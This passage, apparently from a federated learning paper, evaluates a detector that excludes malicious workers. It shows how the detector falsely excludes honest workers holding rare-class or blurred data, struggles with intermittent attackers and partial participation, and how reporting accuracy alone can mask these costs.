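In the run without an attack, every exclusion is a mistake. The server excludes 2% of the 40 ordinary workers, 10% of the five with the rare class and 20% of the five with blurred images. That is an average of 2.3 workers per run, 1.5 of them from the two small groups. Overall accuracy drops by only a point. This might be acceptable in a federation of hospitals, where someone could call the two or three that the server excluded.

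With strongly non-IID data, the server excludes 62% of the workers with the rare class, and the model recognises that class 31% of the time instead of 74%. A paper that reported only accuracy could still present the result as a success, because plain averaging is 36 points below the oracle and the detector recovers 31 of them, or 86%. If the rare class makes up a tenth of the test data, the model's poorer recognition of it accounts for 4.3 of the remaining 5 points. The overall false-alarm rate also hides the problem, since it is only 19% across all 40 honest workers.

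The detector also recovers 86% of the loss when the attack starts in round 150, but recovery is incomplete for a different reason. The server excludes few honest workers and catches most of the attackers, but it takes longer to catch them, probably because their good records have to fade first. The model then has fewer rounds left to recover. A shorter window might help here, but it wouldn't help the workers with the rare class.

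When attackers are active in every third round, the server catches only four of the ten. Final accuracy is 81% with the detector and 78% with plain averaging, so the detector recovers 3 of the 11 lost points. The 81% would look respectable if it were reported without the 78%.

The last run has the lowest false-alarm rates in the table, but it is also the worst at detecting malicious workers. Workers that join 10% of rounds send about 20 submissions each, so for much of the training the server has too little history to judge them. False alarms are low because the server rarely flags any worker, honest or malicious. Results for partial participation should include the number of workers with enough history to judge, and give the false-alarm rate for those workers separately.
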